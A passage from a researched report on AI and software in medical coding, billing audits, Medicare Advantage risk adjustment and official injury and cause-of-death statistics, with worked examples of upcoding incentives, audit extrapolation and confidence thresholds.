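CodeSeeker was the best at rare codes but failed almost completely on injuries, because its fixed steps did not lead it to the codes for how and where an injury happened. The agent could look these codes up and did much better, though it still missed most of them. In most of those cases, its searches had not found the right code. When it assigned a wrong code, it had usually checked the code's entry in the manual first. The entry explains what the code means, but the agent still has to judge whether it applies to the patient.

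In *LearnActCoder*, Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues (2026) used one GPT-5 agent to propose codes and another to reject those with too little support. They also gave the agents written lessons from mistakes on 25 earlier summaries. On 250 summaries from MIMIC-IV, the lessons led the agents to add fewer unsupported codes but miss more real ones. Precision rose from 36% to 40%, recall fell from 48% to 45%, and F1 stayed at about 40%.

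Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so scores will probably rise. They are unlikely to approach 100%, however, because the reference codes are unreliable. In an older part of the data, Ghaffari and colleagues' software attributed a quarter of its disagreements with the reference to gaps in the documentation, typically a recorded code that the discharge summary did not support. No coder had checked that judgement, but Edin and colleagues also found that a single note often lacked the basis for a code. A model that reads just the summary can only guess at such codes.

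### Assisted coding and coding with no human

The evidence for assisted coding is good enough to justify a hospital running its own trial. Both randomised trials found that it saved time, and a coder still made the final decision. *ChatGPT-5 May Speed Up Radiology ICD-10 Coding*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes a comparison that also included a sensible test of accuracy. A clinician coded radiology reports by hand, and another coder used ChatGPT-5. Where they disagreed, a third person chose the better code without knowing its source. This judge chose the ChatGPT-based code more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median time saved was over two minutes per report. Radiology reports are short and narrow, so the result may not hold for a long hospital stay.

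The case for removing the human coder is much weaker. Solventum's *Autonomous medical coding real results* advertises that the company's software has processed 3.8 million charts and encounters, with a median time of 8.2 seconds at hospitals. Neither figure measures accuracy. As of February 2026, De Almeida and colleagues knew of no evidence that fully autonomous systems outperform human coders.

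Small error rates per code also add up over a record. Admissions in Sarvari and colleagues' sample had nine codes on average. If software gets each code right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, 37% of nine-code records will contain at least one mistake. At 99% accuracy, 9% still will. No system tested on full hospital records comes close to 95% accuracy per code across all patients.

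Requiring perfect accuracy would be unfair, since the Malaysian audits showed that human coders do not reach it either. A hospital could decide separately for each type of care, using a shadow test in which independent reviewers judge the disagreements between software and coders. On the South Australian figures, dialysis would very likely pass and psychiatry would fail, so the average for the whole hospital would not help in deciding about either.

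Models like Kaohsiung's need examples of newly added codes, and a hospital that stopped using coders would also lose the people who supply them. Systems that consult the current manuals, such as Corti's, need no retraining when a code is added, but the hospital would still need someone who knows the rules to notice when the software misapplies them.

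## AI in medical billing: higher coding, audits and false claims

American hospitals and insurers earn more when a patient's record lists more diagnoses, or more severe ones. AI tools now write many clinical notes and suggest many billing codes, and their developers often advertise the extra revenue. In September 2026 Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, warned that AI would raise costs in the short term because it would "turbocharge the ability of the current billing systems to work more effectively". *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Oz thought the later savings would justify this. Billed severity has risen where these tools are used, but no study has yet separated the effect of better records from that of inflated ones.

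### Why coding for revenue drifts upward

Suppose a secondary diagnosis of anaemia after blood loss adds $4,000 to a hospital's payment for an admission, and an outside auditor checks 2% of admissions. If the auditor rejects the code, the hospital repays the $4,000 and loses $1,000 in staff time.

| | Auditor would accept the code | Auditor would reject the code |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital assigns it | Gains $4,000 | Gains $4,000 in 98% of cases, loses $1,000 in 2% |
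| Hospital leaves it out | Forgoes $4,000 it was owed | Gains nothing |

The average gain from assigning the code is

gain = G − a × (1 − p) × (G + C)

Here G is the extra payment, a is the audit rate, p is the chance that an auditor would accept the code, and C is the cost of a failed audit. A code with a 30% chance of acceptance is worth $3,930 to the hospital, and even a baseless code is worth $3,900.

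Now suppose the hospital has 1,000 admissions in which anaemia is possible, and its software estimates p correctly for each.

| Admissions | Chance of acceptance | Codes an auditor would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 200 | 30% | 60 |
| 600 | 5% | 30 |

If the software assigns the code whenever acceptance is more than 50% likely, it codes 200 admissions, gets 150 right and misses 90 real cases. Lowering the cut-off to 30% doubles the number of codes to 400. The hospital collects another $800,000 and can expect to lose about $14,000 of it in audits. Of the 200 added codes, 60 are real diagnoses missed at the higher cut-off and 140 are unsupported, although each has something in the record to justify it. The F1 score falls only from 0.68 to 0.66.

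This can happen without anyone intending it. A hospital that compares products by revenue will choose the one with the lower cut-off. A developer that retrains its model on paid claims will treat nearly all the unsupported codes as correct examples, because auditors never looked at them. Deterrence requires a penalty well above repayment, because even if the auditor checked every admission, a code with a 30% chance of acceptance would still earn the hospital $500 on average.

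### More complete records, or inflation?

Developers say their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025, *Policy brief*) agree that busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions and details that the coding rules require. Insurers reply that bills are rising without a matching rise in treatment.

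The best-designed study is of AI scribes, which record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price doctors' services. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,044 a year. UCSF puts the increase at 5.8%.

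Most of that increase probably came from seeing more patients. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week but billed only 0.04 more units per visit, or 0.6 units a week for a doctor with 15 weekly visits. Insurers did not refuse adopters' claims more often, but an insurer can pay a wrong claim without noticing. The physicians also chose whether to use a scribe, and the researchers state that they could not tell accurate coding from upcoding.

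Other reports show larger effects but have weaker designs. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky cite a figure from the scribe's developer that a Virginia health system recorded 14% more HCC diagnoses per visit. HIT Consultant, summarising PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), reports that one system's revenue rose by more than $1,000 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco figure.

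Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* followed six health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Doctors bill office visits at levels from 1 to 5. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. The study had no comparison group, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021, so much of the rise may also have happened at other health systems. In physicians' offices generally, the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 alone grew from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

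Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among software companies or among doctors at unrelated health systems. But coding can be inflated without a conspiracy. In the anaemia example, it doubles because every hospital has the same incentive.

#### Anaemia after childbirth

The insurers' strongest evidence also concerns anaemia. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analyses hospital claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. It compares how often hospitals coded anaemia from blood loss in maternity patients with how often they gave transfusions, a common treatment.

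| Share of maternity admissions | Anaemia, 2022 | Anaemia, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where anaemia coding grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first group, the transfusion rate rose by half while anaemia coding tripled, though Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rate flat. Doctors treat milder anaemia without transfusion, so transfusions need not rise as fast as coding. These hospitals also started from a low coding rate, so part of the growth could be catching up. But catching up does not explain why their coding rate ended well above that of the other hospitals.

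One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the share coded with anaemia had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for anaemia. If those cases were typical, the diagnosis was supported in less than 4.7% of admissions. The system may therefore have missed some real anaemia in 2022, but most of the increase was unsupported.

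The audit came from an insurer with money at stake. Clinical criteria are also stricter than the coding rules, which require only a provider's statement that the patient has the condition. If an AI scribe drafts that statement and a doctor signs it, a coder can follow the rules and still assign a code that fails clinical review.

Wennberg and colleagues do not identify which hospitals used AI. They infer its role from timing, and they cite older studies that found rising severity when people did all the coding. The insurers' national totals have a similar weakness. LaPointe reports an estimate of $942 million over two years. Blue Cross Blue Shield's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* links about $663 million of inpatient spending to AI, apparently including hospitals whose billing resembled that of known AI users. It also reports that one hospital's complexity rating rose 6.7%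 after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at others in its state. A single hospital is weak evidence, since the insurers could have picked it for its steep rise.

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes rising severity to an ageing population, the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics and changes in coding rules. All three are plausible, but the fact sheet's main evidence that patients are sicker is a rise of about 5% in the hospital case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, and extra codes also raise that index.

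Insurers and providers in a working group at the Peterson institute, which produced the PHTI report, both accepted that coding intensity had increased, according to Axios. But labour and supplies still account for more of the increase in care costs than AI does, said a co-author of a report that ranked AI as the top new cost pressure (Fortune, 2026).

Both explanations are probably partly true, in a mix that probably varies by diagnosis. A fair test would give the tools to randomly chosen doctors and have independent coders check the codes against recordings of the visits. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) found few independent studies of accuracy.

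Insurers have already acted without such evidence. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky report that in October 2025 Cigna began paying for many level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. The American Hospital Association objects that insurers often make these cuts automatically, without reading the records. If insurers instead lower their rates for everyone, clinics without AI tools will lose money even though their coding hasn't changed.

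### What coding intensity costs Medicare

In Medicare Advantage the insurer benefits directly, because its payment rises with its members' HCC scores. Coding intensity there means how many diagnoses, and how severe, insurers record compared with what traditional Medicare would record for people of the same health. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, use a measure that MedPAC also uses:

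coding intensity = (contract's risk score / traditional Medicare's risk score) ÷ (contract's demographic score / traditional Medicare's demographic score)

A contract is a group of plans that an insurer runs under one agreement with CMS. The demographic score uses facts such as age and sex but no diagnoses. If a contract's members score 1.20 with diagnoses and 1.04 without, and both averages in traditional Medicare are 1.00, dividing 1.20 by 1.04 gives about 1.15. The insurer has therefore recorded about 15% more illness than demographics would predict. Some of this extra illness could be real if the contract attracts sicker people.

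MedPAC estimated that coding intensity raised payments to private plans by 10% in 2025, or $40 billion. Insurers have long argued that doctors in traditional Medicare record too few diagnoses and that the programme is therefore a poor standard for comparison.

A newer dispute is about how much of the problem of higher coding the current HCC formula has already solved. CMS phased the formula in from 2024 to 2026 and removed some diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often. Marr and colleagues applied it to 2021 data and found scores 5.8% lower than under the old version. Scores fell by 8% at UnitedHealthcare and by 18% at SCAN, a smaller insurer, but hardly changed at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. They generally fell more at insurers with higher coding intensity.

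*Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) discusses a more optimistic estimate by Albanese and colleagues, which suggests that the formula roughly halves the coding gap in 2022 data. After the reduction that CMS already applies to every score, only 1.5 to 2 percentage points would remain, or $6 billion to $8 billion a year at the 2025 rate of $4 billion per point.

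Adler and colleagues warn that this probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that insurers do not adapt. CMS's forecast supports their caution. In its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Advance Notice* (2026), CMS expects the underlying coding trend to raise scores by 2.45% in a single year, more than the whole remaining gap. However, part of that growth would also occur in traditional Medicare, and CMS corrects for that part separately.

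In the same notice, CMS proposed to ignore chart-review diagnoses that insurers do not link to a particular visit. In a chart review, an insurer searches old records for diagnoses nobody submitted, a task well suited to software. CMS estimated that the change would lower payments by 1.53%. Inferred risk scores like those planned for LEAD would go further than this proposal.

### Auditing a sample of charts

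Medicare's main check on insurers' codes is the Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audit. Auditors choose a sample of a contract's members and ask the insurer for the medical records behind each paid diagnosis. Coders then decide whether the records support the diagnosis. To recover more than the overpayments found in the sample, auditors extrapolate the average overpayment to the whole contract.

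Suppose a contract has 20,000 members, and a sample of 200 shows an average overpayment of $400 per member, with a standard deviation of $2,000. Recovering only the errors in the sample would bring in $80,000. Extrapolation gives $8 million, but chance could have produced an unusually bad sample. A cautious auditor therefore claims the lower end of a 90% confidence interval:

20,000 × (400 − 1.645 × 2,000 / √200) ≈ $3.3 million

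With a sample of 35 members, the lower end would fall below zero and the auditor could claim nothing by this method.

Extrapolation also changes the incentive to overcode. Of the 400 anaemia codes the hospital assigned, 190 were unsupported. With a 2% audit rate, it would repay about $15,000 for them without extrapolation, but about $760,000 if an auditor could extrapolate accurately.

In May 2025 CMS announced that it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible contracts every year instead of about 60. It planned to increase the number of records it checked per contract from 35 to as many as 200, depending on the contract's size, and its staff of coders from 40 to about 2,000. Software would flag diagnoses that the records did not seem to support, and coders would verify them. This division of work is sensible, but coders who see only flagged diagnoses will not notice what the software missed,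 so CMS would also need them to read a random sample of unflagged ones.

#### Ranking contracts by coding intensity

CMS could use its coders better if it knew which contracts to examine first. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method for determining this. Some of the researchers also developed Franklin.

The researchers used the records of 128,455 people who left traditional Medicare for a private plan in 2019. These people's 2018 diagnoses provided a common baseline that no private plan had influenced. Within each local market, the researchers compared how often different contracts recorded each condition in people with similar earlier risk. They treated each pair of contracts as a match, won by the contract with the higher rate. They gave more weight to larger differences, larger markets and diagnoses that brought higher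 payments.

To combine the matches, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which can rank sports teams that have not all played one another:

chance that A outranks B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A would win 75% of their matches. Fitting the strengths to all the results ranks 427 contracts, so two contracts can be compared even if they never share a market.

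Under the contracts with the most intensive coding, patients received relevant treatments less often for all five conditions checked, which suggests that some of the diagnoses were doubtful. In one simulation, auditing the top 10% of contracts in a fairly inaccurate ranking caught 83.6% of misreported diagnoses, compared with 10% when contracts were chosen at random.

That result depends on misreporting being concentrated in a few contracts. When misreporting was common and evenly spread, the same approach caught less than 20%. The researchers consider concentrated misreporting more realistic because most conditions are rare, but contracts do not necessarily misreport rare conditions unevenly. In Los Angeles, the share of people coded with complicated diabetes ranged only from 13% to 18% across contracts, though the method narrows such differences. Many ranks are also uncertain because half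 the contracts had 49 switchers or fewer. Chang and colleagues present the ranking as a way to prioritise audits, not as proof of improper coding.

#### The allowance for errors in traditional Medicare

Insurers have fought extrapolation in court by arguing that the HCC weights already reflect coding errors in traditional Medicare. Suppose real heart failure adds $5,000 to a person's yearly cost, but one in ten heart failure codes in traditional Medicare is wrong and adds nothing. The regression then gives heart failure a weight of $4,500. An insurer with 100 coded patients, 90 of them real cases, receives $450,000, which equals the added cost of those 90 cases. If auditors take back the payments for the ten wrong codes, the insurer keeps only $405,000. Insurers therefore want CMS to subtract an allowance for traditional Medicare's own errors before it demands repayment.

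CMS accepted such an allowance in 2012 but rejected it in a 2023 rule, which also provided for extrapolation from the 2018 payment year onwards. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas vacated the rule in a case brought by Humana, finding that CMS had changed its reasons for rejecting the allowance without giving insurers a chance to comment. The government appealed that November. The ruling was procedural, so CMS could still audit contracts and write a new rule, but it had lost the rule that let its greatly enlarged audits recover the most money.

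### When software chose the code

The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the federal government liable for three times the loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud, but an honest mistake does not create liability. Software has no knowledge in this sense, so a court has to ask what the people who chose, configured and supervised it knew.

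The clearest example is Vohra Wound Physicians, a company that treats wounds in nursing homes. In 2025 the Justice Department alleged that Vohra had programmed its records software to bill Medicare for surgical removal of tissue even when the doctor had performed a cheaper procedure. That November, Vohra agreed to pay $24 million.

In the much larger Kaiser Permanente case, the Justice Department alleged that Kaiser used software to search patients' histories for unbilled diagnoses and pressed doctors to add them to their notes, sometimes more than a year after the visit. Kaiser settled for $556 million, according to Trilliant Health. Both cases ended without a trial, so neither produced a ruling on how the law treats a code that software chose.

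The American Hospital Association points to two other recent cases against insurers. Aetna settled for $117.7 million in March 2026, and Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare in May over alleged upcoding in Medicaid.

The case is harder when nobody programmed the model to overbill. A hospital has actual knowledge if its own review shows that most of its anaemia codes are unsupported and it keeps submitting them. Cancelling the review to avoid learning the answer is deliberate ignorance. Reckless disregard would probably cover a hospital that knows of a substantial risk of false codes but bills without checking. A hospital that tests its software properly but misses an unusual error has a good defence.

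Being able to defend each code offers less protection than it seems to. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether a defendant knowingly submitted a false claim depends on what it believed at the time. A reasonable interpretation that its lawyers find later is not enough. An email proposing a lower cut-off "for revenue" could therefore hurt the defence more than ambiguity in any single record could help it.

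A provider that discovers an overpayment from Medicare must generally return it within 60 days, although it can suspend the deadline for up to 180 days to investigate related errors. Knowingly keeping the money can itself violate the False Claims Act. A provider that finds overpayments in a small sample of machine-assigned codes must therefore find out how far the problem extends.

### The record a provider needs

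To defend a machine-assigned code, a provider has to show that the patient had the condition and that its own checks were adequate. The software's confidence score would establish neither. The following records would form a usable audit trail:

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The passage and test results behind the code, with author and date | A clinician diagnosed the condition, with evidence |
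| The recording or transcript, if software drafted the note | The note reflects what happened at the visit |
| The software version, its settings and the edition of the coding rules | Why the software proposed the code |
| The proposed code and what the reviewer did with it | A person made the decision |
| Independent recoding of random samples, with results for each code | What the provider knew about errors |
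| Corrections and refunds | The provider acted on what it knew |

Auditors often lack a recording of the visit. GAO found that some AI scribes may not store recordings or transcripts, which weakens Trilliant Health's argument that scribes make fraud easy to check because they create a digital record of every visit. Without a recording or transcript, an auditor can compare the billing code only with a note that software also wrote. Keeping these records creates privacy risks, so a provider might retain a random sample for a limited period. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, and disabling any feature that accepts suggestions automatically.

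A signature alone is weak evidence of review. Shryock (2026) points out in *Your AI scribe is saving you time* that every AI-written note carries the physician's signature, and that auditors and lawyers have begun to read these notes closely. A log of the reviewer's decisions can help or harm the provider. A log in which a coder accepted 99% of suggestions within a few seconds each would suggest that nobody was checking them.

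Auditors who sample coded records should count unsupported codes as well as missed ones. The American Hospital Association (2026) has recommended that vendors test coding tools for hallucinations (content with no basis in the record). Such tests would catch an invented diagnosis but not the more common problem of a real finding that is too slight to justify the code. To catch that problem, a provider needs coders who review the record without seeing the software's suggestion and whose pay does not depend on which codes they choose.

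## Workplace injuries and causes of death: machine coding in official statistics

Statistical offices assign codes for counting and earn nothing from any particular code, so they lack the motive to overcode that hospitals and insurers have. But nobody disputes a wrong code on an injury report the way an insurer can challenge a bill, so the offices have to look for errors themselves. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now uses a model for part of its coding of workplace injury descriptions, and the French centre CépiDc does the same for causes of death. In a test, the American model was more accurate than the human coders. The French combination of rules, a model and people agrees with the older method on 96.6% of death certificates, but it still miscounts some causes of death.

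### Six codes for each injury

Every year BLS collects more than 200,000 short descriptions of injuries from employers. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives the example of a registered nurse helping a patient into a wheelchair. The patient slipped, and the nurse strained their lower back trying to catch the patient. This description receives six codes, for the occupation (registered nurse), the nature of the injury (strain), the part of the body (lower back), the event (overexertion in catching), the source (patient) and a secondary source (none).

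Until 2014, people assigned all of these codes. According to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, the office then trained a logistic regression, which learned from past cases how strongly certain words and pairs of words were associated with each code. The office switched to a neural network in 2018 and to a transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2021. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) illustrates why word order matters with the examples "a man fell on a car" and "a car fell on a man", which contain the same words but describe different injuries.

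BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the percentage of codes that the software assigned:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Event | Source | Secondary source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 14 | 25 | 0 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 59 | 74 | 0 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 | 91 |
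| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 73 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 79 |

The share fell in 2020 because of COVID-19 and in 2023 because BLS revised its injury codes.

Staff still assign the remaining codes. BLS's *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a chapter of its methods handbook, adds that they have instructions to review every automatic code. With 200,000 injuries a year, six codes each and 92% of codes automated, staff would review about 1.1 million codes a year, so most reviews are probably brief. The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* instead states that the software lets staff focus on complex or uncertain cases.

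The current model is harder for outsiders to examine than its predecessor. BLS published the source code of the 2018 network, but as of October 2024 it could not yet share its trained version of the newer model outside the office. The newer model is built on an open-source language model trained on unfiltered internet text, and Oh lists possible inherited bias among the challenges.

### Coders and models against a panel of experts

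Measure compared human coders with software on 1,000 injuries from 2011. Three experts from different regions coded each case without seeing the original codes or consulting each other, and reviewers in the national office settled disagreements. The table shows how often each method matched the final expert code.

| | Original coders | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
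| Nature | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | not tested | 85.0% |

The neural network made 39% fewer errors on average than the manual process, even though that process included automatic checks and two levels of review. Some disagreement is unavoidable. Any two of the experts agreed only 70.4% of the time, partly because employers write job titles like "firefighter/paramedic", and the classification has separate codes for the two jobs but no combined code.

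A model can outperform the people whose codes it learned from, probably because many of their errors were inconsistent. If coders get 700 of 1,000 similar injuries right and scatter the other 300 over a dozen wrong codes, the right code is by far the most common, and the model will learn to assign it every time. But if most coders make the same mistake, the model will learn it.

The network was weaker on rare codes. Its macro-F1 for events, which gives every code equal weight, was only 0.44, though the coders' was lower, at 0.32. Its accuracy rose to 86.7% for broader groups of events, which published tables often use. All 1,000 test cases came from 2011, and the training data covered 2011 to 2015, so the results do not show how well the model would code injuries from a later year.

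### What a confidence threshold depends on

For each injury, the model assigns a probability to every possible code. BLS accepts the most probable code automatically if its probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise a person chooses the code. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a set of slides by Measure, describes choosing the threshold by testing every value on the expert-coded cases. Each test uses the model's code above the threshold and the human code below it, and BLS keeps the value that gives the best overall quality.

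Under this method, the model should code a record whenever it is more likely than a person to be right. The threshold can therefore be low. Coders got only 52% of event codes right, so a prediction with a 60% probability of being right may be the better choice.

All of this requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose an office receives 100,000 records and the model codes 80,000 of them automatically, with an average confidence of 97%. If the true accuracy is also 97%, those records contain 2,400 errors. If it is 93%, they contain 5,600. The office cannot detect the additional errors from the confidence scores, because the same 80,000 records pass the threshold with the same scores in both cases.

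People can detect the problem by recoding a random sample of the automatically coded records without seeing the model's codes. Among 400 records, they should find about 12 errors if the accuracy is 97% and 28 if it is 93%, a difference they would easily notice. The slides report that BLS's predicted probabilities were close to the true ones, and recommend holding back a sample of cases and reassessing continually. However, a sample of 400 would reveal little about rare codes, because a code that applies to one record in 1,000 would probably not appear in it.

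### A cancer classifier that can decline to answer

American cancer registries extract facts about each tumour from pathology reports, and the National Cancer Institute requires software for this task to be at least 97% accurate. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, describe a neural network that learns during training when to abstain, instead of relying on a threshold applied afterwards. They trained and tested it on 1.04 million reports that people had already coded.

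| Task | Accuracy if it answers every report | Accuracy if it may abstain | Reports answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site of the cancer | 91.8% | 97.6% | 82% |
| Histology (cell type) | 78.6% | 97.5% | 21% |
| Detailed site | 68.7% | 97.5% | 28% |
| Side of the body | 91.7% | 97.6% | 79% |
| Behaviour, such as malignant or benign | 98.0% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| All five | 52.2% | 97.5% | 13% |

The model met the target, but a registry using it would still need a person to supply at least one answer for 87% of reports.

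The 97% is also only an average. The model abstained on 94% of the study's 9,258 reports of mixed ductal and lobular breast cancer and gave the wrong cell type for all the others. A registry that counted only the automatic answers would record no cases of this cancer. Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels, since the registrar who assigned the original code may have used documents that the model never received.

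### How one cause of death is selected

A doctor who certifies a death usually lists several conditions, but the main statistics count one underlying cause per person. The World Health Organization defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading directly to death or, for an injury, the circumstances that produced it (cited in Coudin and Robert, 2024, *Les statistiques sur les causes de décès*).

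CépiDc's documents give the example of a 55-year-old woman whose death certificate lists cardiorespiratory arrest, fluid around the lungs, cancer that had spread to the lungs, and breast cancer. Each condition resulted from the next one on the list. The underlying cause of death is therefore breast cancer, and the immediate cause is cardiorespiratory arrest.

A coder cannot always take the last condition on the list as the underlying cause, because some codes can never be an underlying cause and doctors sometimes write sequences that the international rules do not allow. For example, rules introduced in 2016 do not accept viral hepatitis as the result of another disease.

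Software has applied these rules for decades. Sweden introduced an American program called ACME in 1987, according to *The Swedish cause of death register*, and now uses Iris, as France does. Iris first standardises the doctor's wording and looks up each diagnosis in a dictionary. A component called MUSE then applies international decision tables to the resulting codes and selects the underlying cause. *Linking death registration and survey data*, which describes an Irish study that used Iris, notes that the program also produces a written explanation of how it applied the rules. An auditor can use this explanation, which a neural network does not provide, to trace how the program selected the cause.

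Iris's weak point is its dictionary, because Iris rejects any certificate containing a phrase that is not listed there, and a person then has to code it. Iris fully codes about half of Swedish certificates and a little over 60% of French ones.

Rules also make mistakes. The French word "sur" can mean "on" or "as a result of", and Iris can treat it as a causal link when the doctor did not intend one. Staff checked 936 certificates from 2023 in which this seemed likely and changed the underlying cause in 89% of them. Because the error came from a known rule, they could search for the certificates it might have affected. To search for a neural network's errors in this way, they would first have to find a pattern in them.

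### Rules, model and people in France

CépiDc did not have enough staff to code the 38% of certificates from 2018 and 2019 that Iris had rejected, and European rules require countries to deliver each year's figures within 24 months. Its researchers had already built an experimental model with a reported accuracy of 97.8%, compared with about 75% for Iris on the same certificates (Falissard, Morgand and colleagues, 2020, *A Deep Artificial Neural Network−Based Model for Prediction of Underlying Cause*). The production model has a harder task, because Iris has already coded the certificates with standard wording. Eurostat's *Methodological note on provisional 2018-2019 cause of death data* describes the French figures as the first cause-of-death data coded partly by AI.

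Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues (2023), in *Combining a deep-learning-based approach*, explain that the model translates the text of the certificate, along with facts such as the person's age and sex, into a code for each condition, followed by the underlying cause. CépiDc can use that cause directly or run MUSE on the model's codes to select one under the official rules. A second model chooses between the proposed causes.

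Statistics Korea's research institute has tested a similar idea on 693,587 death certificates. In *Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea*, Lee and Im (2025) trained separate language models to code each condition, to select a tentative cause and to predict the final one.

*Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023* (Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest French figures. The percentages in the first row exclude deaths for which CépiDc received no certificate.

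| Year of death | Rules | Model | People | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 62% | 34% | 3% | excluded |
| 2021 | 61% | 23% | 14% | 2% |
| 2022 | 61% | 24% | 13% | 2% |
| 2023 | 62% | 21% | 15% | 2% |

People now code far more certificates than they did when the model was introduced. About half of the 95,000 they coded for 2023 were chosen at random, which provides an unbiased check and fresh training data. People also code sensitive deaths that Iris rejects, including maternal deaths, deaths of young children and deaths of people with HIV. CépiDc does not train the model on certificates the model coded, so its errors do not enter the training data.

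Most of the rest were certificates on which the model had low confidence. For each category in a European list of causes, CépiDc estimated how many of these certificates people would have to code so that 97% of deaths in the category matched the older method. This target required 34,454 certificates, while a target of 94% would have required 9,519.

This targeting seems to work. In the 2018–2019 data, coding a certificate that the model was unsure about improved accuracy 2.4 times as much as coding a random one. Chen and colleagues found no such advantage when they simulated the review of hospital codes. The French office looks for low-confidence certificates within the categories where the model is known to be weak, which may explain the difference.

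The confidence scores are still imperfect. In the evaluation of the 2023 data, 11 categories fell short of the 97% target, down from 34 a year earlier. Boulet and colleagues suggest chance and the movement of certificates between categories as reasons for the shortfalls. CépiDc had also reused the previous year's formula for the scores without refitting it, so drift may have contributed.

#### What the accuracy figures measure

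| Share matching the older method | 2018–2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates Iris rejected, model only | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Certificates Iris rejected, after people recoded some | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| All certificates, detailed code | 93.4% | 96.6% |
| All certificates, European category | 95.5% | 97.9% |

The model alone did no better in 2023 than in 2018–2019, although the test certificates were not identical. Nearly all the improvement came from having people code more of the difficult certificates.

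The 96.6% figure measures agreement with the codes that Iris and human coders would have produced, which can also be wrong. It counts every certificate coded by rules or people as a match, so all the disagreements come from certificates that the model coded. Roughly one in seven of these model-coded certificates has a different detailed code from the one a person would have given it.

CépiDc also checks results that look improbable, such as prostate cancer in a woman, whichever method produced them. Staff reviewed about 8,400 certificates from 2023 for this and other reasons. They changed the underlying cause in 39% of those coded by rules, 32% by the model and 22% by people. These rates apply only to certificates that were already suspicious, but they show that human codes also need checking.

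### Errors that cancel out and errors that add up

In statistics, the direction of coding errors can matter more than their number. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports BLS estimates of injuries in 2023 and 2024 that led to time off or a change of duties. The largest group was overexertion, repetitive motion and bodily conditions, with 946,290 cases, followed by contact incidents, with 860,050.

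If a model miscodes 5% of overexertion cases as contact incidents and 5% of contact incidents as overexertion, the errors mostly cancel out, and the overexertion total falls by less than 0.5%. A better model that codes every contact incident correctly but still miscodes 5% of overexertion cases as contact incidents would make about half as many errors. But its totals would be 898,975 for overexertion and 907,365 for contact incidents, so an agency that used them to set its priorities would wrongly treat contact incidents as the leading problem.

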